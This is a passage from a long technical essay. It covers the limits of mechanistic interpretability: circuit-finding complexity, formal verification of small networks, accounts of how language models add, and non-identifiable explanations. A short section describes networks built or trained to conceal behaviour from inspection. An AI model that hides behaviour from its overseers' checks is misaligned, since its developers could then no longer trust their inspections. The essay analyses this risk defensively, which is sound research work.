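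A circuit that produces this "yes" needs the input, the output, three friendship neurons and a neuron for each person in those friendships. Three friendships involve three people if those people are all friends with one another, and at least four otherwise. The network therefore has a circuit of eight neurons exactly when such a trio exists. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would also give a fast method for finding groups of friends, and therefore for solving every problem in NP.

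Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can guarantee one within any percentage we choose of the smallest size, even if it may run longer for smaller percentages. These two results leave open whether a polynomial-time method could always find a circuit of, say, at most twice the smallest size.

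They also ruled out fast methods that fail on only a small number of networks, under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. Hard cases could still be a small share of all networks. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a fast method could fail on an enormous number of them and still succeed on 99.9%.

### Which questions about circuits are tractable

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to most of the questions researchers ask about circuits. One such question is about patching, in which a researcher copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another to see which of them transfer the behaviour.

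| Question | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Does a small circuit produce the output by itself? | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete |
| Does removing a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does patching a few neurons transfer the behaviour? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do a few neurons include a part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
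| Which circuit works and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not another? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

Finding the smallest set of neurons for any of the first four questions is also hard under every kind of approximation described above, even in shallower networks.

One hard question does become manageable if researchers can narrow it to a small set of neurons. Suppose they want to know whether a behaviour on a known input would persist whichever of 20 particular neurons were removed, alone or in combination. There are about a million combinations, so they can answer the question by running the network about a million times. That number stays the same however many other neurons the network has.

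The most useful of the tractable cases is the circuit with at least one indispensable neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. To find one, we can line up all the neurons and consider removing more and more of them from the front. Removing none leaves the behaviour intact and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. We can find such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the stretch where the change must occur, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

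The resulting circuit works, but most of its neurons may be unnecessary. A stricter test, which checks that removing any single part breaks the circuit, can still be misleading. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a toy example in which one part of a network computes the right answer, while two other parts compute an irrelevant quantity and cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three parts breaks the circuit, but removing the two irrelevant parts together leaves a circuit that works perfectly.

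Many automated tools for finding circuits work by removing components one at a time and keeping each removal that does little harm. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such tools are fast because they solve something like the quasi-minimal problem, and that this explains why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another fast method. The computation it needs grows with roughly the square of the number of places it examines in the model, which is slow enough growth to be practical. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the smallest circuit every time.

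The difference between the table's two columns matters for the same reason. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers currently count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset. Testing a proposed circuit this way takes only one run per input in the dataset. This easier test is understandable, since checking the circuit on every possible input can require an enormous search, but a circuit can pass it and still fail on inputs outside the dataset.

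### Easier questions, and structure that helps

Two papers from 2026 show how much the difficulty depends on the exact question. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition of a sufficient reason. A set of features counts as an explanation if fixing them keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

For a single decision, the problem remains NP-hard, even for decision trees and even if the explanation only has to be free of superfluous features rather than as small as possible. No fast method can guarantee an explanation within any fixed factor of the smallest possible size. If the probability is instead averaged over all the decisions in a fixed dataset, a simple method finds an explanation without superfluous features in polynomial time, even for neural networks. Fast methods can also find an explanation whose size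 is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest.

Adding a true fact to an explanation can make it worse. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors is on, and each sensor is independently on half the time. The alarm is sounding now because the second sensor is on, while the first is off. If we fix neither sensor and let both vary, the alarm sounds with a probability of 75%. If we fix the first sensor as off, which is true, the probability drops to 50%. Because of this, we can't safely build or trim an explanation one feature at a time.

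On average, however, adding a fact never makes the outcome less predictable. With neither sensor fixed, two randomly chosen situations have the same outcome 62.5% of the time. If they also share the state of the first sensor, the figure rises to 75%. We can therefore start with all the features and discard them one by one, as long as the average stays high enough. If we had to keep a feature at one stage, we will still need it after we discard others.

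Adolfi and colleagues find that questions about the whole network are harder to answer than questions about one input, while Bassan and colleagues find that they are easier. The results don't conflict, because Adolfi and colleagues require an answer that holds for every possible input, and Bassan and colleagues average over a list of examples. An average is much easier to compute, but it can hide rare misbehaviour.

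In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) considers when a system could make all the same decisions without one of its inputs. In general, determining this is about as hard as solving an NP-complete problem, even for a system with only two possible decisions. But Simas answers the question completely for a program that recognises digits. The program divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible images. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary over all possible images.

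Simas could avoid going through billions of images because the program is a decision tree. Each branch gives the same answer for a whole range of images, so comparing the branches with one another is enough. The general problem is hard because a program may have no helpful structure, or may have structure that nobody has found.

### The worst case and the usual case

Defenders of interpretability can reply that trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the worst case. For example, satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions, is NP-complete. Yet modern SAT solvers can solve many large problems from industry by exploiting the problems' structure. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the NP-complete questions about circuits into SAT and use the same solvers.

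Finding the best possible weights for a network is also NP-hard in general, but developers still train very capable networks because they need only good weights. Researchers may similarly need only a good circuit. The networks in the hardness proofs are also designed to encode puzzles about groups of friends, and there is no obvious reason training would produce such networks.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing tools often disagree or find circuits that aren't faithful. I don't find this evidence strong, because the tools may be failing only because they are crude, and not because the problem is hard for trained networks.

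*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a better test. It uses automated provers to find circuits in image networks. In the main experiment, the researchers took three images at a time and looked for a circuit whose output stays within a set tolerance of the network's output for those images and every slightly altered version of them. They compared the results with the usual approach's, which checks the circuit only on sample images.

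| Network's task | Parts to choose from | Usual circuits that hold for all the altered images | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The usual approach took less than a second in every case, but most of its circuits failed on some slightly altered image. The proven circuits never failed in this way and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 parts instead of 16 for recognising objects. A second type of guarantee, which allows for changes in the activations of parts outside the circuit, took up to 90 minutes.

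The researchers also looked for the smallest circuits. They first found small sets of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. Any working circuit must contain at least one part from each set, so the smallest collection that includes a part from every set gives a minimum size for the circuit. Finding that collection is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers can often do it quickly. In some runs on the digit network, the minimum matched the size of a circuit the researchers had proved to work, so they knew no smaller one existed.

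This supports the reply, because a problem that is NP-hard in general was solvable for some trained networks. But the networks were tiny, and each guarantee covered only inputs close to a few images. The authors acknowledge that today's provers can't handle state-of-the-art models. If the time needed grows exponentially with network size, success on 72 parts is little evidence about a model with billions of weights.

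Somani (2026) tried something similar with language models in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. In a model with about 8,000 weights, an automated solver proved that small circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets gave the right answer on all 128 inputs of each task. It also proved that no small change to the circuit's last activations would change the answers.

The same approach failed for a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The circuits Somani found there were nearly always right, but not always. Somani then changed the model, replacing some of its attention heads with short programs and removing a type of operation that is hard for solvers. This produced a circuit for quotation marks with just three connections, which the solver verified on 1,280 prompts in about a minute. The solver also found an input outside that set on which the circuit fails. For brackets,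 which require essentially the same algorithm, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

Somani concludes that, at this scale, researchers have to build what they want to verify. This is useful to developers who are willing to design their models for inspection, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights, but less encouraging for anyone who wants guarantees about a model that already exists.

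### Networks built to hide something

The worst case does occur for some networks. Vaintrob granted that cryptography can hide a behaviour from every efficient inspection. If so, no efficient method can reliably detect hidden behaviour in all networks, regardless of how they were made.

We can conclude much less from this about networks trained in the ordinary way. Hiding a behaviour so well takes deliberate effort, while ordinary training adjusts the weights only to improve the outputs. The weights may still be very hard to understand for other reasons. A developer who controlled and recorded the training therefore has better grounds for trusting an inspection than someone who downloads a finished network from a stranger.

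The distinction could become less clear if developers trained a model to pass the inspections. Training would then favour any weights that pass, including weights that conceal a behaviour instead of removing it. Developers can avoid this by keeping some of their inspection methods out of training.

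## Whether a trained network contains an algorithm simple enough to state

No search, however fast, can find a simple algorithm in a network that doesn't contain one. The standard reply assumes that trained networks do. Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that large language models have no such algorithm for their valuable capabilities.

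### The argument from expert systems

Expert systems were the leading kind of AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". These systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach.

Cheng argues by contradiction. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model with human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of a language model are precisely those that rules can't capture.

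The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates rules with an expert system, the term has to cover every possible set of rules, including those nobody has written, but the evidence that expert systems are weak comes only from the ones people wrote. This matters because the network that adds modulo 113 had a trigonometric rule in its weights before any researcher wrote it down, and interviews with experts in arithmetic would hardly have produced that rule.

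Any language model's weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them, are already a complete set of rules for the model. If these rules don't count as human-readable, it must be because there are too many of them.

Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules could capture what the paper calls continuous coupling, in which the best value of each variable depends on all the others. One of the paper's examples is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle and much else.

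But coupled quantities can have a short description. The planets all pull on one another, and each pull changes the positions that determine later pulls, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. Cheng would count the equation as one more discrete approximation to a continuous world, but an approximation can be as accurate as its user needs. A language model's weights also stay fixed while it runs, and the activations in each layer depend only on the layers before it, so the weights don't all act on one another as Cheng describes.

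Even if no set of rules covered everything a model does, rules might still cover many of its valuable abilities. To exclude this possibility, Cheng would have to show that programmers in the 1980s had already captured everything that rules can.

Cheng also argues that machines can't supply the explanation for us, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully explaining itself, and a larger system would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and doesn't stop a program from printing a complete copy of its own code. People might also be able to check a larger system's explanation without understanding the system, just as they can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

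The history of expert systems is still evidence that no short list of rules in familiar terms could do the work of a language model. Skilled people spent decades trying to write down what experts know, and if such a list existed, somebody would probably have found at least a good part of it. The rules, if there are any, must be very numerous or refer to quantities that experts can't name. This is enough to support Cheng's practical advice, which is to protect people mainly by restricting what AI systems can do, while continuing interpretability research for the local understanding it provides.

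### Generalising and memorising

One reason to expect some structure in a trained network is that it does well on inputs it never saw in training. The complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits to store. The network trained on 30% of the entries, or about 26,000 bits. It got nearly all of the others right, whereas a network that had only stored the training answers would have had to guess and would have been right about once in 113 tries.

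The training answers and the short program that trained the network can therefore reproduce almost the whole table in about a third of the space. In this sense, a network that generalises has compressed its data, even if it has far more weights than the table has entries. The argument doesn't show what kind of structure the network has found, because either one exact rule or a hundred rough, overlapping rules could fill in the missing entries.

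Memorised facts such as random telephone numbers don't allow this kind of compression, because nobody can work out one from the others. A measure called sophistication separates the two cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, suggests that something like it could help to express the structure of a network. To find an object's sophistication, you describe the object in two parts. The first part specifies a set that contains the object, and the second picks the object out of that set. If the second part looks random, the first contains all the structure, and its length is the object's sophistication. A long series of coin flips has very high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because the only thing worth knowing about it is that it's random.

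By this measure, a directory of random telephone numbers has a very simple structure, however many numbers it lists. If a network had memorised the directory, an explanation could describe how the network stores and retrieves a number, and treat the numbers themselves as data. The standard reply requires only that the structured part be short enough to state.

The division is less clear for most of what a language model has learned. A person's name, for example, is a clue to their nationality but doesn't prove it. A model can therefore combine a rule of thumb with a list of exceptions, and the list may be very long.

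### Two accounts of how language models add

Simple arithmetic is a good test of what a language model has learned, because the model could memorise the answers or learn a method, and people already know several methods. Two groups of researchers studied how models add and reached different conclusions, although both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems and used patching to find which parts of each model mattered. In Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the model, which has 16 layers, then produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers matter much for any one operation.

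Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern. For example, one responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, so on the problem 226 − 68 it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many possible answers, and the model answers 158 because that number gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorisation.

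They used a program to sort 91% of the important neurons into such types, requiring at least 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those its rule covered. To test whether the types mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that the type's rule covered, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

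The rules of thumb also don't seem to be left over from an earlier method. They developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied only the addition of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that their three models represent each number by its size and by its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. They call this a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

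The circles work like the Clock in the small networks. To add 47 and 38, a model could move 8 steps from 7 on the ten-number circle, passing zero and ending at 5, and 38 steps from 47 on the hundred-number circle, ending at 85. The smaller circles help to separate 85 from its neighbours, which are very close to it on the largest circle. But 85 and 185 have the same position on all four circles, because they differ by 100, which is a multiple of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Only the part of the representation that records size can distinguish them.

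To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one problem, then replaced its representation of the first number with the one for a different number. Using the real representation raised the score of the new correct answer by 8.34. Using the helix formula instead raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial formula with as many terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16 and a general statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.65. The models therefore probably represent numbers in other ways too.

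In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, attention heads bring the two helices together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the later layers turn it into an answer. The model can solve 80% of the problems with all but about 1% of its neurons frozen at their average values. When the researchers also replaced the inputs to the unfrozen neurons with trigonometric formulas, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

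| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Problems | Four operations, on numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Proposed method | Many separate rules of thumb | Adding positions on four circles |
| Important neurons | 3,200 per operation in Llama3-8B | About 4,600 in GPT-J |
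| Main result for those neurons | 91% match a type of rule | Formulas keep about 75% of performance |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. Matching 91% of the neurons to a rule doesn't mean the rules would produce 91% of the answers. Nikankin and colleagues also report that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right, but that figure is for the circuit's real components, with everything else frozen. It shows that they located the computation but doesn't show that they described it correctly. The trigonometric formulas passed a harder test, in which they replaced the real values, though a good part of the performance was lost.

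The two accounts are also more similar than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 counts as a rule of thumb in one account and as a readout of the ten-number dial in the other. A wave that repeats every 100 numbers stays high over a long run of neighbouring answers, so a neuron that follows it can look like one that responds to a range.

The two accounts still differ on whether the model's components work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron contributes to the answer separately. In the trigonometric account, the model first computes a position that represents the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that a representation of the sum exists in the middle of GPT-J, but they couldn't isolate the step that computes it from the two inputs, which is the addition itself. They also allow that the trigonometric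 method may be one of several that a model uses at once, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

Both accounts are much longer than the rule for addition that children learn. The idea of the trigonometric method takes a few lines, but the formulas for GPT-J's neurons have 27 fitted numbers each, or about 124,000 in total. A list of 3,200 rules of thumb is still far shorter than a table of the half a million additions in which both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000. Both accounts describe structure that covers many cases at once, which counts against these models having simply memorised their sums.

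Whether a network uses one algorithm or many rules of thumb matters for prediction mostly when we want to predict its errors. If we know that a leap-year program ignores the rule about century years, we can say exactly which years it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues checked whether their models failed on problems to which too few rules applied, but the problems with wrong answers had more applicable rules on average. On those problems, the rules' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. To predict an error, we would therefore have to add up the contributions of hundreds of neurons, which is not much easier than running the model.

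These results come from models that read each number of up to three digits as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method people use on paper.

### Networks trained to be readable

If ordinary training produces tangled methods, developers could train networks in a way that favours simple ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those in dense models of similar ability, so some of the complexity in a dense model is unnecessary for that level of performance, at least on simple tasks such as closing quotation marks.

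The researchers could make a readable circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections. A completely faithful account of even a simple behaviour can therefore be much longer than the diagram that conveys the idea.

Making models sparser also makes them less capable at a given size. Using larger models reduces this loss, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. No one knows whether sparse training would preserve the abilities that make those models valuable. If some of these abilities depend on very many weak connections, Cheng's conclusion could be partly right even though the proof fails.

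A readable sparse model doesn't directly explain an existing dense one, since the two may have learned different methods. Gao and colleagues tried to connect them by training a sparse model along with simple maps, called bridges, that convert activations between it and a finished dense model. They trained these so that a combination of some layers from one model and some from the other would still predict the next token well. A researcher could then change a readable feature in the sparse model and use a bridge to see what the same change does in the dense one. The bridges make the two models' activations comparable, but they don't guarantee that both models compute them the same way.

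*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested explanations of single weights in four models: one of OpenAI's sparse code models, a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The researchers hope that a better method of dividing up a dense model's weights would make such explanations work for dense models too, but nobody has found such a method yet.

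### Whether every striking fact has an explanation

Studies of particular networks can't establish that explanations exist in general. ARC has tried to state the general claim as a precise conjecture, starting from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would be sure that something explained it.

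The conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is about reversible circuits. A circuit here is a fixed series of simple operations on bits, and it is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture concerns a striking property that a reversible circuit with 3n-bit inputs and outputs might have: no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

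If the circuit scrambled its input at random, this would be astonishingly unlikely. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about 1,024 of their outputs to do the same. The probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

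Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. ARC's example is a circuit that flips every bit. It turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones, so the output can't end in zeros. Anyone can check this one-sentence explanation against the circuit without testing any inputs.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and either accepts or rejects the explanation. For every circuit that has the property, the program would accept at least one explanation whose length is polynomial in the circuit's size. For 99% of random circuits, it would accept no explanation.

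The time limit is essential because a circuit with a rare property always has a shorter description. Suppose it takes N bits to specify a circuit, and one circuit in 2ᵏ has the property. We could list all the circuits with the property and specify one by its position in the list, which takes only N − k bits plus a definition of the property. But to use this description we would have to test an enormous number of circuits, and we wouldn't learn why any of them has the property.

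The 1% allowance means that an acceptable explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the remaining 2n. The first n bits then don't affect the ending, so there are only 2ⁿ distinct cases, and the chance that none of them produces an output ending in n zeros is about 37%. Some of these circuits will have the property for no further reason. The checking program must therefore accept "it leaves the first n bits alone" as an explanation, although many circuits that fit this description don't have the property.

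If the program were allowed no mistakes on random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists don't believe this. There is no similar consensus on the weaker conjecture, which allows some mistakes, but Eric Neyman of ARC acknowledged in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

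The conjecture was still an open assumption in ARC's 2026 account of its work. ARC had formulated it in 2023 and, according to a note added to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, had stopped working on it directly. The conjecture may never be proved, even if it is true. ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) may make a refutation easier to find. It proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so a counterexample to one of those would also count against the original.

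In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed networks with random weights whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent, as the outputs of random reversible circuits are. Networks that replace negative sums with zero don't have this property, because their outputs for different inputs grow more alike with every layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from each neuron's result, so that it averages zero, makes the outputs almost independent if the network is wide enough.

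Instead of outputs that end in zeros, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a network whose outputs are never all negative on a large set of inputs. If a network has 20 outputs, each negative half the time, all 20 should be negative for about one input in a million. If that never happened on a billion inputs, it would need an explanation. They don't claim to know whether one must exist. They write that if the conjecture is false, circuits nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect them inside AI models.

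That inference is unjustified, because a single family of unexplained circuits would refute the conjecture, even if such circuits were extremely rare and training never produced them. But even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't fully support the standard reply. It would show that a checkable explanation exists, not that anyone could find it or that a person could understand it. ARC doesn't need people to understand the explanations, but it does need to find them. It hopes to do this by watching a network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, since the structure might be hard to find in the finished weights.

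ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might still make it lose faith that trained networks can be explained. A trained network predicts its data far better than a random one, which is the kind of striking property the conjecture concerns. So far, ARC has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to identify and use the structure. Continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag", according to the 2026 account.

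## When several explanations fit the same network

Even if a network contains an algorithm simple enough to state, researchers may find several explanations of it that pass every test they have. None of these explanations is then identifiable. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it.

### Two formulas for one function

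The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One formula for it is

(A or B) and not (A and B),

and another is

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The formulas agree on all four pairs of inputs, so nobody could tell from a network's outputs which of them it uses. But their intermediate steps are different, and changing a step can reveal the difference. Suppose we hold "A or B" at 1 in one formula and "A and not B" at 1 in the other, whatever the inputs are:

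| A, B | Normal output of both formulas | Output with "A or B" held at 1 | Output with "A and not B" held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The altered formulas give different outputs when both inputs are 1. Researchers can also alter a step in a network by patching the activations they think hold it, then check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. But first they have to decide which neurons hold the step and which activations count as 1, and different decisions can make different formulas pass this test.

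### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They treated two explanations as incompatible if the explanations attributed different algorithms to the network, or the same algorithm to different neurons.

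One common strategy is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then label each of its neurons with a logical step. This network had 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, each had 535.8 sets of labels consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500. The other strategy is to start with a formula and look for neurons that behave like its steps under patching. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every patching test, with at least one for each formula.

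These large numbers arise because the same neuron can be labelled in more than one way. For one circuit in another network of the same size, the researchers list all 24 sets of labels. One neuron in it has three levels of activation: highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A logical step has only two values, so anyone labelling the neuron has to choose a cutoff between two of these levels. If the cutoff is below the middle level, the label is "not both". If it is above, the label is "neither". Both labels are correct but incomplete, because the neuron distinguishes all three cases.

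Other sets of labels differ only on input combinations that never occur. For example, a later neuron in the same circuit receives "not both" and "neither" as its inputs. "Neither" can't be true when "not both" is false, so two labels for this neuron that differ only for that combination describe the network equally well.

The total therefore includes many trivial variations, and the tests do rule out many explanations. Of 56 XOR formulas the researchers tried on this second network, only four had a match that passed. That still leaves several explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single one out. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

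They repeated the count on many networks, leaving out those for which they found no explanation:

| Strategy | Median number of explanations with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then label it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose a formula, then match it | 8 | 3,700 |

The figures for circuits are underestimates because the researchers counted only circuits that leave out a large part of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for a formula.

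Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect was no longer significant beyond four functions. The researchers expected this reduction because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity. Language models do a huge number of things at once, which might leave fewer explanations for each, but they are also far wider than these networks. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

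Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these can combine with any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

### Different circuits, same computation

Rival circuits in a language model may be more alike than they look. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in five models from the open Pythia family. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. They used an automated tool to find 75 circuits for tokens at several levels of frequency, from common to rare.

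Circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. Those differences had suggested that the models handled rare tokens in a special way. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token found different connections, probably because the models have redundant connections and small accidents determine which ones the tool keeps.

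To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the rules used different parts of the network. The researchers didn't look for differences within a component, so they can't rule out that a component treats rare tokens specially.

They also found that a common test of circuits is too lenient. It keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the tool discarded, and this raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. A stricter test keeps only the selected connections.

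The number of competing explanations may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports exhaustive tests on small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

### Translations that are too powerful

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's steps. They usually allow only simple rules, such as reading a step from a single direction in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible rule, however complicated. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task.

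The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as they can for text, and that the network gives the right answers. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that each layer keeps all the information about the input. For each output, every layer must have some possible activations that would lead to it. Finally, the network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. The authors argue that real networks nearly meet these conditions.

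If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough translation can work like an enormous lookup table. For each patching test, it can store the algorithm's answer and activations that make the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the translation rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

Their experiments show that such translations can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and chooses accordingly. With a complicated translation, this algorithm matched untrained Pythia models almost perfectly, though their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. On a simpler task with a very small untrained network,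 the match was over 80%. These networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that the network gives the right answers.

The match broke down when the researchers tested the translation on names they hadn't used to fit it. Simple linear translations also gave more sensible results, since one model's match with the algorithm improved roughly in line with its performance as it learned the task. But the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations, and there is evidence that networks represent some features nonlinearly. Researchers may miss these features if they allow only linear translations, but with no restriction they can match a network to almost any algorithm.

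Philosophers have discussed for decades the similar problem that almost any physical system seems to run almost any program if we can label its states however we like. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the most useful way to approach such questions is through generalisation and prediction. By that standard, the match with the untrained models is a poor explanation, since it fails as soon as the names change.

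Restricting researchers to linear translations doesn't remove every false explanation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

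We can also patch along the direction halfway between the two. Copying the value along it from a sentence about a woman to one about a man moves the activations partly towards "feminine" and partly towards "plural". If the shift is large enough, the model writes "are" instead of "is". The patching test then suggests that the model gives women plural verbs, which is false. The researchers found combined directions like this in a Pythia model with a billion weights.

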